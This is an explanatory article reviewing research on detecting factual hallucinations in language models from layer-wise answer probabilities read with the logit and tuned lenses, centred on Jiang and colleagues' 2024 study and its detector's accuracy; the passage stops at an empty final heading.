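# Layer-wise answer probabilities as a signal of hallucination in large language models

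## How can an answer's probability be read before the last layer?

Large language models generate text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, they compute a probability for every item in a fixed vocabulary, using a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Users see only the final output, but anyone with access to the model's internal numbers can estimate, after each layer, how probable a given answer would be if the computation stopped there. These estimates, plotted against layer number, form the answer's trajectory.

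The way an answer's probability changes across layers may help detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) reported that the probability of a correct answer tends to rise sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then stay above the probabilities of other candidate answers, while the probability of a hallucinated answer rarely does. If that held generally, a program could flag doubtful answers from a single run of the model, without checking them against a reference source. To be useful, the pattern would also have to add information beyond the probability at the last layer. Nearly all the evidence on both points comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answering short factual questions.

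"Hallucination" is used loosely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods. In its example, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was asked for the first author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. The paper separates such errors, which conflict with the training data or the outside world, from answers that contradict the prompt itself, such as a wrong count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Research on how answer probabilities change across layers mostly concerns errors about the outside world. The definition that fits it best is in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026), which defines a factual hallucination as a fluent answer of the correct type that is false, such as the wrong city when asked for a birthplace.

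That definition covers wrong answers with different causes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and distinguishes them from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. The probability of a common misconception could, in principle, rise across layers as steeply as that of a true fact, so a signal that detects confabulations may miss misconceptions.

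Jiang and colleagues study a narrower case, the known-fact hallucination, in which the model answers one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly. They also count replies such as "not clear from the provided biographical information" as wrong, although most people would call that declining to answer.

### What a layer does

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare word can take several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a browser tool for inspecting models. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that vector in turn. Llama-2-7B-chat, the main model Jiang and colleagues study, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of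 32,000 tokens.

Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block. Attention moves information between positions in the text: at each token it can draw on the vector of that token and of earlier tokens, but never of later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, which some papers call the feed-forward network) processes each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to what was there before:

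h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

In this formula, h_l is the vector at one position after layer l, a_l is the output of that layer's attention block, and m_l is the output of its MLP block. The running total is called the residual stream. The state after layer 20 is therefore the state after layer 10 plus twenty updates, two from each of layers 11 to 20.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the vector gives that token's score, called its logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Under greedy decoding, which Jiang and colleagues use throughout, the model outputs the token with the highest probability, appends it to the text, and runs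 again to get the next one.

The model performs this computation at every position and uses the vector at each one to predict the next token. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the answer comes after "is", so only the vector at "is" predicts it. The last prompt position is also the only one where attention can reach the whole question. Researchers therefore read the trajectory there. Jiang and colleagues add that, in practice, earlier positions show little trace of the output token.

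### Two ways to read an unfinished state

The logit lens takes the readout that the model normally applies once, at the end, and applies it after every layer:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

Norm is the model's own final normalisation and W_U is its output matrix, so the method needs no training. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form and applies it to the running total and to the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.

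Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace the technique to a 2020 blog post on GPT-2 and show what it amounts to algebraically. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the model's final logits equal

W_U · Norm(h_l + all the updates from later layers)

and the logit lens is what remains after setting those later updates to zero. It gives a counterfactual reading: the distribution the model would output if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Of course they do contribute. As Lincroft and colleagues caution, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information on which the model relies further on may never appear as a top-ranked token at all.

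Common software returns the final layer's state already normalised, so a researcher who normalises it again distorts the end of the probability curve. Ruscio and Thompson made this mistake in an earlier version of their paper, and it affected one of the paper's conclusions. On 50 prompts per model, the state normalised once reproduced the model's top token in 96–100% of cases, compared with 16–88% for the state normalised twice.

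The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. Belrose and colleagues developed it because the plain lens favours some tokens systematically and gives poor readings on several families of models. Their formula is

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l is a constant that represents the average contribution of the remaining layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A_l translates from the coordinates in which layer l represents information to those the output matrix uses. Together they form an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. For a model as wide as Llama-2-7B-chat, A_l has about 17 million entries, while a new output matrix for layer l would have 131 million.

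The model stays frozen during training. Every correction starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a plain logit lens. Over 250 steps, an optimiser then adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the lens's distribution closer to the model's last-layer distribution, as measured by KL divergence. Belrose and colleagues used the model's own output as the training target, rather than correct answers, so that training would not push the lens to learn facts the model had not learned.

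The choice of target also affects what a curve means. A tuned-lens reading is a prediction of the model's final output from the state at layer l. If the emitted token has a high probability at layer 12, the output was predictable from that state, which can happen whether the output is right or wrong. The two lenses can also produce visibly different curves for the same token in the same run, so a claim about a token's trajectory should specify the lens.

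### A three-token example

In this hypothetical example, a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", receives the prompt "The capital of France is". The logit lens gives the logits below at four depths.

| Layer | Logits (Paris, Lyon, the) | Paris | Lyon | the | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
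| 24 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Softmax converts the logits to probabilities. At layer 24, the exponentials of the three logits are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the first probability is 54.6 divided by 64.7, or about 0.84.

The trajectory of "Paris" is 0.21, 0.33, 0.84, 0.98. Its largest rise, 0.51, occurs between layers 16 and 24. This is a late jump, an abrupt increase in a token's probability in the middle-to-late layers. Reading the probability after every layer would locate the jump more exactly. There is no agreed threshold for "abrupt", but the detector that Jiang and colleagues trained doesn't need one because it takes the whole trajectory as input.

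The size of a jump in probability depends partly on softmax. In logits, the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" grows by two between layers 16 and 24, and by two again between layers 24 and 32. The probability of "Paris" rises by 0.51 over the first interval but only 0.13 over the second, because a token that already has most of the probability has little room to gain more. A steep rise in probability therefore does not by itself show that those layers contributed more.

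Rank is a token's place when the vocabulary is sorted by probability. "Paris" ranks below "the" at layer 8, ties with both other candidates at layer 16, and ranks first alone at layers 24 and 32. A token has sustained dominance if it ranks first from some layer through to the output, which in this example begins at layer 24. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) measure the same starting point in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*. They call it prediction depth, a term from image recognition research for the layer at which the top prediction changes for the last time.

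A late jump in a token's probability and sustained dominance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an even split would give each token a probability of about 0.00003, so a token can be the most probable one while its probability is still very low, then rise slowly through the remaining layers. A token's probability can also jump before another token overtakes it.

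The scale of the curve also depends on which tokens the softmax includes. Kim and colleagues use multiple-choice questions and compute probabilities over the answer letters alone. With four options, an answer's probability starts near 0.25 if the model gives each letter about equal probability, whereas it would start near zero over the full vocabulary.

The last column of the table gives the entropy, which summarises the whole distribution at a layer in one number:

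H_l = −Σ p_l(v) · log p_l(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.10 for three tokens and about 10.4 for 32,000. In the example, entropy rises between layers 8 and 16, even though "Paris" is gaining probability, because "the" loses its early lead and the distribution flattens. Yang and colleagues build their detector entirely from per-layer entropies. Entropy does not depend on which token is ahead, so it can be computed without choosing a token to follow, but it also cannot distinguish a model that gives most of its probability to "Paris" from one that gives most of it to "Lyon".

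### The emitted token and the gold token

In the example, "Paris" is both the token the model outputs and the right answer. If the prompt were instead "Interpol has its headquarters in the city of" and every number in the table stayed the same, the model would still output "Paris", but it would be wrong because the right answer is Lyon.

The emitted token is the one the model outputs, and its probabilities are the same as before, at 0.21, 0.33, 0.84 and 0.98. The gold token is the first token of the correct answer, and its probabilities are 0.21, 0.33, 0.11 and 0.02. The gold curve shows the failure, because "Lyon" is tied with the emitted token at layer 16 and has almost no probability by the end. But picking out that curve from the thousands in a real vocabulary requires already knowing that the answer is Lyon, which would make a detector unnecessary. Anyone who can run the model and read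 its states can get the emitted curve, but in this invented case it looks exactly like the curve of a correct answer.

The formulas don't establish whether real hallucinations behave this way, or whether the probabilities of their emitted tokens rise later, to a lower level or more gradually than those of correct ones. That requires experiments, and only experiments on emitted tokens can show whether detection works. Gold-token curves are useful for diagnosis after the fact, for instance to show whether the right answer was ever readable in a run that produced a wrong one.

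Papers do not always distinguish the emitted token's probability curve from the gold token's, so a reader has to check which one a figure plots. Jiang and colleagues plot three curves: the correct token when the model answers correctly, where emitted and gold coincide; the correct token when the model answers wrongly, which is a gold curve; and the wrong token that the model produced, which is an emitted curve. The first two differ dramatically, but much of that difference comes from selecting failures in which the model did not produce the correct answer, whose probability could therefore hardly end high. Comparing the first and third curves is fairer, because under greedy decoding both tokens rank first at the last layer and any difference must lie in how they reached that rank.

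To judge a new answer, their detector needs only the first token the model produced, traced back through the layers. Training the detector, however, requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Ruscio and Thompson work mainly with gold tokens and say that their interventions are not a method for correcting answers without knowing the right one.

The last point of the emitted trajectory, 0.98 in the example, is the probability of the answer's first token at the output, which can be read without a lens. Scores that use only the output probabilities, such as this one or the entropy of the same distribution, measure final-layer confidence. A detector that uses the full curve also uses this last point, so good performance alone is weak evidence that the earlier layers help. To show that they do, the detector has to outperform one that uses only the last point.

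Both kinds of curve follow a single token, but an answer may need several. "New Delhi" and "New York", for example, may share a first token. Jiang and colleagues mark an answer as correct if it appears within the first ten tokens of output, but their curves describe only the first token, so the label can depend on tokens the curves don't measure. Alternative names cause a similar mismatch, since "Holland" and "the Netherlands" begin with different tokens.

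Models may also begin with filler before they give the answer. Ruscio and Thompson found that base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, frequently do this when the prompt contains no worked examples. They therefore put three solved questions before each prompt and accepted a run only if more than 70% of the fully correct responses began with the first token of an accepted answer. In their eight main models, the figure was 96.3–100%. Without such a check, a flat gold curve may mean only that the model was about to produce filler such as "It is" before the answer.

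### How to score a detector

A detector gives each answer a risk score, such as one minus the probability of the emitted token at some layer. Its quality is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Farquhar and colleagues equivalently describe it as the chance that the correct answer receives the higher confidence. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

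Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. They form six pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Accuracy is the share of answers that the detector labels correctly. It depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an answer as a hallucination. With a threshold of 0.3 or 0.6, the detector labels four of the five answers correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. At 0.45, it misses one hallucination and raises one false alarm, so its accuracy is 60%. The AUROC is 0.83 whatever the threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

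Accuracy also depends on the share of wrong answers in the test. If 80 of 100 answers are wrong, a detector that flags every answer is 80% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. Yang and colleagues balance right and wrong answers within every dataset and report AUROC. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy, so their percentages mean little without the share of test answers that were hallucinated, and they cannot be compared directly with an AUROC. A user cannot tell from a high AUROC where to set the detector's threshold, or how many correct answers it would then flag.

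## Why might a recalled fact and a wrong answer develop differently across layers?

A late jump in an answer's probability would make sense as a sign that the answer is correct if models retrieved stored facts over a few particular layers and produced wrong answers by a different process. There is good evidence that models retrieve facts this way. It is less clear that wrong answers come from a different process, and some recent work suggests that many of them don't.

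### How a model retrieves a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute the model has to supply. They used two older open-weight models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, and about 1,200 prompts per model that the model answered correctly.

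Researchers stopped the last position in the prompt from attending to chosen parts of it, over a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%. The relation mattered at earlier layers than the subject.

From these and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall as three stages:

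1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP blocks add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token.
2. **Relation transfer.** Attention carries the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** Attention in the upper layers takes the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched subject and adds it to the vector at the last position.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measured enrichment, the build-up of related information in a subject's vector, by multiplying that vector by the output matrix and finding what share of the 50 top-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, deleting the updates from early MLP blocks cut it by about 88%, while deleting those from attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

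Extraction could produce a late jump in the answer's probability. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention block's update to the last position had the model's eventual output as its top token. This happened in only about two layers per prompt on average. In the subject's own vector, the same token had an average rank of about 1,000. If a couple of layers write such a low-ranked token into the last position, its probability there should rise abruptly. This rise is an inference, since the experiments measured separate updates and not the token's trajectory. They also included no wrong answers.

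The stages may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models hold factual associations more in attention than in MLP blocks, whereas early MLP blocks matter most in GPT-style models. The depth at which an answer's probability jumps in one model family is therefore a poor guide to where it will jump in another.

### How a wrong answer could bypass retrieval

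Under the retrieval hypothesis, a retrieved answer appears suddenly at the depth where the model extracts it, but a guess need not appear suddenly. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a mechanism that could make a guess develop differently. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Attention heads, which work in parallel inside an attention block, attended less to unknown entities, and the difference was large in heads that extract attributes.

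They also found directions in the vector at the entity's last token that were active almost exclusively either for known entities or for unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced attention to the entity even when the model knew it. Adding the "known" direction increased attention and could also cause a hallucination. The chat model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" direction. A model can evidently attend strongly to a subject even when there is no fact to extract.

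A model can also retrieve the right answer and still give a wrong one. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted wrong answers by whether the correct token ever reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. They attributed the error to extraction if it did, since the model had failed to select the attribute it retrieved, and to enrichment otherwise. Extraction failures made up 77.9% of the errors in Llama-2-7B-chat, 69.8% in Pythia and 32.7% in GPT-J. In extraction failures, the subject was usually more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

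A wrong answer that comes from a learned association might look much like recall inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text, and the same association gives a correct answer when the question is where he studied. A model that completes a prompt about the little-known Brenda Johnston with "Portland" has no such association to use.

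Researchers separated wrong answers into two kinds by blocking attention from the subject and measuring how much the output distribution changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Of the 8,787 wrong answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 16% were associated. Because the threshold is an average, some correct answers also fall below it, and the unassociated group probably includes errors that still depend partly on the subject.

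Associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers. Their strong dependence on attention to the subject follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined them, but corrupting the vectors at the subject and at the last position also affected them and correct answers similarly, which the definition does not require. Output distributions tended to have low entropy for both, and were more spread out for unassociated hallucinations. The probability of the answer token distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but for associated hallucinations the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

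The retrieval hypothesis therefore gives a reason to expect a missing or weaker jump only when the wrong answer doesn't come from an association with the subject. Associated errors are a minority in this dataset, but they are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of all answers about the least popular third of subjects and 14% of all answers about the most popular third.

### The rival hypothesis: any answer arrives suddenly

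An abrupt rise in probability may simply be how a specific answer reaches the last position, whether it is right or wrong. Early layers favour common words, which is one reason to expect this. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open-weight models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first after the opening layer in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early choices. "Portland" and "Honolulu" are both rare compared with words like "the", so either would have to overtake such words at some depth. However, Gupta and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare right and wrong answers, and a rare token can overtake common ones gradually.

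*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Rana asked four instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, 2,256 factual questions. The correct answers all came from a set of 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. After every layer, Rana recorded the state at the last prompt position, which is the same vector a lens would read.

For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the states of the questions to which the model gave that answer to get an answer centroid. A question wrongly answered "Chile" therefore counted towards the Chile centroid. Rana computed the centroids from half of the subjects and tested on the other half. Readability is the share of test questions whose state was closer to the centroid of the model's answer than to that of any other answer of the same kind. Chance is about 4% for countries and 10% for sports.

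In every model, readability rose steeply at a single layer, which Rana calls the onset layer:

| Model | Onset layer | Depth | Readability one layer earlier | At onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

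The jump was 41–52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages, but only 7–19 for sports, the one kind of answer that is not a name. Hidden states also kept clustering more tightly around their centroids for about ten layers after the onset, so the process is less sudden than it appears from the readability curve alone.

The centroids tracked the answer more than the wording or topic of the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, at 90% of the model's depth, centroids built from one type of question, such as citizenship, identified the answers to other types 91% of the time. Readability stayed at 94% after Rana removed the directions that the output matrix uses for the answers' names. A logit lens depends on those directions, so its trajectory may jump at a layer other than the onset layer.

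The readability figures don't show whether wrong answers arrive as suddenly as right ones, because they combine the two and leave out answers too rare to have a centroid. When two models gave different answers to the same question, at least one was wrong, yet at the onset layer each model's state was nearer the centroid of its own answer than that of the other model's answer in 66–88% of cases. So wrong answers are often already in place by the onset, though it is unclear whether they got there in one step.

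Rana then tested whether the position of the state affects the output. For each of 121–233 wrong answers per model, the experiment changed the state at one layer to

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

where h is the original state, c_given is the centroid of the wrong answer and c_right is the centroid of the right one. Before the onset, this corrected 0–1% of the answers. At 90% of depth it corrected 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random moves of the same length produced the right answer in only 2–4% of cases. The method worked about as well in the other direction, and turned 68–89% of right answers into a chosen wrong one.

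The late moves are large, at 42–49% of the state's length, and Rana acknowledges that they could write the answer into the state directly. But size doesn't explain why the early moves failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, a 17% move corrected 36% of wrong answers at the onset layer and at most 2% before it, where even a 44% move corrected at most 4%. These results fit the idea that the answer reaches the last position at a particular depth and overwrites whatever was there, but Rana did not test this.

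The study also looked at near misses, in which a model answered the open question wrongly but chose the right option in at least three of four multiple-choice versions. Rana compared three ways of telling these from other wrong answers:

| Score | AUROC across the four models | Requires the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer's centroid at the onset layer | 0.75–0.82 | Yes |
| Rank of the right answer in the output probabilities | 0.77–0.82 | Yes |
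| Model's confidence in its own reply | 0.49–0.66 | No |

These numbers describe differences among wrong answers, so they don't measure how well a method detects hallucinations. The output rank also did better than the centroid rank in three of the four models, so there is little reason to think the onset layer held information that the last layer had lost.

Rana is an independent researcher working alone, and the results cover only short questions with a closed set of answers. Still, the results are evidence against sudden arrival being specific to correct answers.

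### When a correct token loses probability

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, show that a correct token's probability can fall as part of normal processing, so a fall does not necessarily mean the model has lost the right answer. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed only the lists in which every item was correct.

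When a model listing three Chinese cities has already written "Beijing", repeating it would be a mistake, even though it is still a true answer. Yan and Jia separately decoded the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks at the last position. From the middle layers onwards, MLP blocks raised the logits of all three answers, including any already given. From about layer 28, attention gave negative logits to the answers already on the list, and MLP blocks strengthened this effect.

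A correct token can therefore gain support and then lose it even when the model answers correctly. The experiment measured the contributions of individual blocks, not the token's full trajectory, so it doesn't show how far the token's probability would fall. It also concerns questions with several right answers. If a question has only one, such as a person's birthplace, late suppression of the correct token would be harder to explain as avoiding repetition. But a detector that treats late falls in probability as a warning would still need to rule out cases where the model is avoiding repetition.

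### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses make different predictions about how the probabilities of emitted tokens change across layers for right and wrong answers. A difference in height between these probability curves is weak evidence, though, because wrong answers may have lower final probabilities on average. Their curves would then be lower near the end even if all answers developed in the same way. A fairer test would match right and wrong answers by final-layer probability and compare their curves at earlier layers.

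| Comparison of emitted tokens | Retrieval hypothesis | Any answer arrives suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers with equal final probability | Wrong answers rise more gradually or at other depths, on average | Both rise equally sharply, at similar depths |
| Associated and unassociated hallucinations | Only unassociated ones lack the usual jump | Both jump |
| Wrong answers about well-known and obscure subjects | The jump is missing more often for obscure subjects | Popularity makes little difference |

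Jiang and colleagues study known-fact hallucinations, in which a model answers a question wrongly but answers another wording of it correctly. These are a hard test for the retrieval hypothesis because the model presumably has the fact and a usable representation of the subject. If the model extracts the wrong attribute, the wrong token's probability could jump just as a correct token's would. The probability curve should be flatter if the wording prevents extraction altogether.

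## What did the 2024 study of known-fact hallucinations find?

The claim that a late jump and sustained dominance mark a correct answer comes mainly from Jiang and colleagues, who presented it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024. They trained a detector on the curves of correct answers and known-fact hallucinations, and it labelled up to 88% of answers correctly. However, they did not test whether final-layer confidence would have done as well, and many of the wrong answers they studied differ from the right ones in ways other than correctness.

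### The questions and the replies

The facts come from COUNTERFACT, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each record links a subject to an object through a relation, such as Canada to Ottawa through "capital". The 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects, with about 60 objects per relation, so many records share an answer.

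Jiang and colleagues turned these facts into more than 30,000 prompts, each stopping just before the answer. They wrote three or four templates for each relation. The templates for capitals, where X is the subject, were "X's capital is", "The capital city of X is", "X, which has the capital city" and "What is X's capital city? It is".

The researchers reworded prompts that left the kind of answer unclear. For example, they changed "X plays as" to "X, plays in the position of" so that the model would name a position on the field. Some prompts were still ambiguous. "X premiered on" could lead to a date or a television channel, and a person who "used to work in the city of" one place may also have worked in others. Each fact has only one listed answer, so a true reply can count as an error.

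Llama-2-7B-chat then completed the prompts, and the researchers selected facts for which it got some wordings right and others wrong. Two details of this selection affect the later results. The researchers removed replies containing a negation from the correct group, presumably because "not mathematics" includes the right word without giving the right answer. They describe no such filter for the wrong group. In the pairs of runs they compared, the correct reply began with the first token of the listed answer, while the wrong reply could begin with any token.

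### One fact under two lenses

The paper's worked example concerns the mathematician Isaac Barrow. Given "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", the model answered correctly. Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied "not clear from the provided biographical information". The emitted token in the failed run is therefore "not", and the gold token is the first token of "mathematics". Jiang and colleagues plotted three curves under each lens:

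| Token and run | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| "mathematics", successful run | Rises well before the last layer | Rises at about the same depth |
| "mathematics", failed run | Stays low throughout | Stays low throughout |
| "not", failed run | Appears almost at the last layer | Present from the first layer onwards |

The two readings of "not" look contradictory, but the two lenses estimate different things, so both can be accurate.

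Jiang and colleagues interpret the tuned-lens curve as a guess that the model forms at the start and keeps, but there is a simpler explanation for this example. "Not" is common after "It is", whoever the question is about, so a lens could predict it from the end of the prompt alone, which would not be possible for "mathematics". The prompt in the successful run also ends differently, with "in the field of", which needs a noun after it. The two prompts therefore concern the same fact but differ in grammar at the position where the lens reads.

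Jiang and colleagues open the paper with a diagram of a more familiar kind of error than this non-answer. A model names Ottawa as the capital of Canada for one wording of the prompt and Toronto for another. Both replies are cities, so a difference between their curves would be much harder to attribute to grammar.

### The average curves

The curves averaged over each relation broadly followed the Barrow example. Under the tuned lens, right answers mostly appeared around layer 20 of 32, while wrong ones appeared earlier. Under the logit lens, right answers stayed readable from where they first appeared to the output, while wrong ones appeared only in the last two layers. In failed runs, the correct token's probability mostly stayed low under both lenses.

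Jiang and colleagues conclude that a successful run passes through an extraction point, after which the model retains the answer and prepares to output it. In their account, runs that produce wrong answers skip this step. The average curves for right answers fit this retrieval hypothesis well.

Wrong answers appear earlier than right answers under the tuned lens but later under the logit lens, so the timing is a warning sign only for a given lens. Under the logit lens, wrong answers appear only in the last two layers, which is fairly abrupt. The statement that hallucinated tokens rarely rise abruptly therefore describes the tuned-lens curves better than the logit-lens ones.

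Averaging can also hide jumps. Suppose three wrong tokens each go from a probability of 0 to 0.9 in a single layer, at layers 10, 18 and 26 respectively. Their average climbs in steps of 0.3 over 16 layers, and with hundreds of tokens the steps would merge into a slope. A gradual average could therefore come from wrong answers that rise gradually or from wrong answers that jump at different layers.

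The researchers also counted how often each token ranked first or in the top five under the logit lens. For each relation, they found the layer before the output at which this happened most often, and then averaged those peak shares over relations:

| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, successful run | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Right answer, failed run | 31.3% | 56.7% |
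| Wrong answer, failed run | 68.0% | 92.7% |

The paper's summary of its findings focuses on the contrast between 78% and roughly 30%, which are both figures for the right answer. A detector can follow only the tokens the model emits, and the gap between the two emitted tokens is much smaller, at 77.6% against 68.0%. The gap almost disappears for the top five.

These shares don't measure how long a token keeps its lead, because they describe only one layer per relation. For example, wrong tokens could reach 68% only in the layer just before the output, which would fit their late appearance under the logit lens, while right tokens might lead for ten layers. The evidence for a longer lead is in the plots of rank by layer, and the paper does not quantify it.

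The 31.3% figure shows that the right answer was sometimes the most probable at an earlier layer, even though the model's final answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues plot a case in which the correct token became about as probable in the failed run as in the successful one, at the depth where extraction normally occurs, before its probability fell. They think most failures are different, since the right answer usually never became the most probable at any layer.

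### Which blocks favour the wrong answer

To trace these differences to parts of the model, the researchers measured how far each attention and MLP update at the last position moved the state towards a given token's row in the output matrix. In successful runs, attention and MLP updates contributed about equally to the right answer, most strongly around layer 20. In failed runs, updates around that depth also moved the state somewhat towards the right answer. Near the end of the model, though, MLP updates moved it away from the right answer and towards the wrong token, particularly in the final layer.

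Jiang and colleagues describe this as the MLP suppressing the right answer. However, their plots show each contribution as a change in probability, and probabilities must sum to one, so an update that raises "not" lowers "mathematics" even if it does nothing specific to "mathematics". Yan and Jia also found late MLP blocks working against correct tokens in runs where the model made no mistake, so late suppression does not identify an error, though it could be part of how errors arise.

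A second experiment tested causes more directly. In over 200 pairs of runs, the researchers set the output of one attention or MLP block at one position to zero and measured the change in the tracked token's probability. In the first half of the model, zeroing a block at the subject's position affected this probability when the model answered correctly, but had little effect when it answered wrongly. At later layers, zeroing a block at the last position had the largest effect in both cases.

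Jiang and colleagues infer from the two experiments that the model processes the question poorly in its early layers, so its middle layers extract too little about the subject, and late MLP blocks then favour the wrong answer over the right one. This resembles the unassociated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues later described, which depend only weakly on the subject. But the first word of a non-answer such as "not clear from the provided biographical information" could fit almost any subject, so its probability might depend little on Barrow's name even if the model had processed the name normally. Separate results for wrong names and non-answers would distinguish these explanations, but Jiang and colleagues report only combined results.

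### The detector and its accuracy

The detector is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting examples into two groups. It treats each answer as a point whose coordinates are the emitted token's probabilities at successive layers, and it learns a boundary between right and wrong answers. For a 32-layer model, each answer has 32 coordinates with one lens and 64 with both. Jiang and colleagues shuffled all the curves, trained the SVM on 80% of them and tested it on the remaining 20%.

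The researchers repeated the experiment on a larger Llama 2 chat model and on two models without chat training, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B. All four models date from 2022 or 2023. The table gives the share of test answers that the detector labelled correctly.

| Curves used | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat | OPT-6.7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.839 | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.824 |
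| Tuned lens | 0.854 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.764 |
| Both | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.865 | 0.822 |

The 88% in the abstract is the highest of these twelve results, but the logit-lens results vary little across three model families, from 0.824 to 0.856. The detector is therefore unlikely to work only because of some peculiarity of Llama 2.

Combining the lenses raised accuracy over the better single lens by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points for the Llama models, by less than one point for OPT, and not at all for Pythia. The paper doesn't give the number of test curves. If there were 1,000, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.86 would be about 1.1 points, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

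### What the accuracy leaves open

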